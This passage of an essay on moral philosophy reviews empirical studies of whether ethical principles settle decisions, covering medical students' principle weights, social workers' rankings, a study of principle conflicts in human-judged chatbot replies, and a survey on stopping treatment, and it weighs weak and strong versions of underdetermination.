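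| Principle | Average weight | Correlation with how ethical students rated the action in Dr Heron's case |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Justice | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| Autonomy | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Confidentiality | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Beneficence | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Truth-telling | 0.12 | −0.14 |

None of these correlations was statistically significant, nor were those for the other three scenarios. The strongest of the 24 was −0.17, so differences in how much weight students gave a principle accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in their verdicts. Students who cared most about confidentiality in general judged Dr Heron's case much like everyone else.

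The study could easily have missed a modest effect. With 94 people, a true correlation of 0.2 would fail to reach significance about half the time. The weights were also unreliable. The students averaged 0.32 on a measure where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is random answering, above the recommended limit of 0.1. Their weights varied little, which makes a correlation harder to detect. First-year students may also use principles differently from doctors who have worked with them for years.

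Page concludes that people say they value the principles but do not use them directly in making decisions. Her results do not support so strong a conclusion. Ross would expect a duty's weight to depend on the case, so he could accept that confidentiality matters greatly in general and still think that grave danger outweighs it here. A student who reasoned this way would be using principles, but the weight she gives each principle in general would not predict her verdict. Page considers a similar explanation, in which the details of a case change how much each principle counts. Page's findings are a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to settle conflicts by ranking principles in advance.

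She also cites an earlier study by Ruth Landau and Rujla Osmo, who asked Israeli social workers to rank twelve principles. Protection of life was the most common first choice, but only 45% ranked it first. They agreed little about the rest of the order and did not apply their own rankings consistently across cases, so a fixed ranking, whether shared or personal, would not easily explain their decisions.

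### A count of conflicts

Unlike these studies, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how often principles conflict. It used two collections of paired chatbot replies in which human judges had already picked the better reply. It applied 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm", and found that at least two principles favoured different replies in 15 to 20% of pairs. Where at least one principle favoured a reply and none opposed it, the judges still rejected that reply 28.9% of the time in one collection and 14.4% in the other. A language model, GPT-4o, decided which reply each principle favoured, and the principles were not the judges' own guidelines, so the judges may have been following other standards, or the model may have misapplied these ones. The conflicts are also milder than the doctor's, because a third reply might have satisfied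 both principles.

### Which version of the claim the evidence supports

The evidence bears mainly on the weak version of the claim, that principles sometimes leave a choice open. Fox and Stocking's survey supports it best, because the respondents had the same information and their agreement broke down when the patient's directive and the family no longer both favoured stopping treatment. But nobody corrected the respondents' mistakes or checked that they shared principles, so the argument for the weak version still rests more on examples such as the doctor's.

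The survey cannot show how common such choices are, because Fox and Stocking designed the cases to vary the wishes of patients and families. A hospital where most families agree with the patient's directive would have far fewer hard cases than they described.

These studies do not support the strong version of underdetermination, that principles never settle any choice. When the patient and the family both wanted treatment to stop, 93% of respondents gave the same answer, and the natural explanation is that respect for the patient's wishes settled it. The studies do not test O'Neill's claim that principles never fix every detail of an act, because nobody asked the consultants what they would say to the family.
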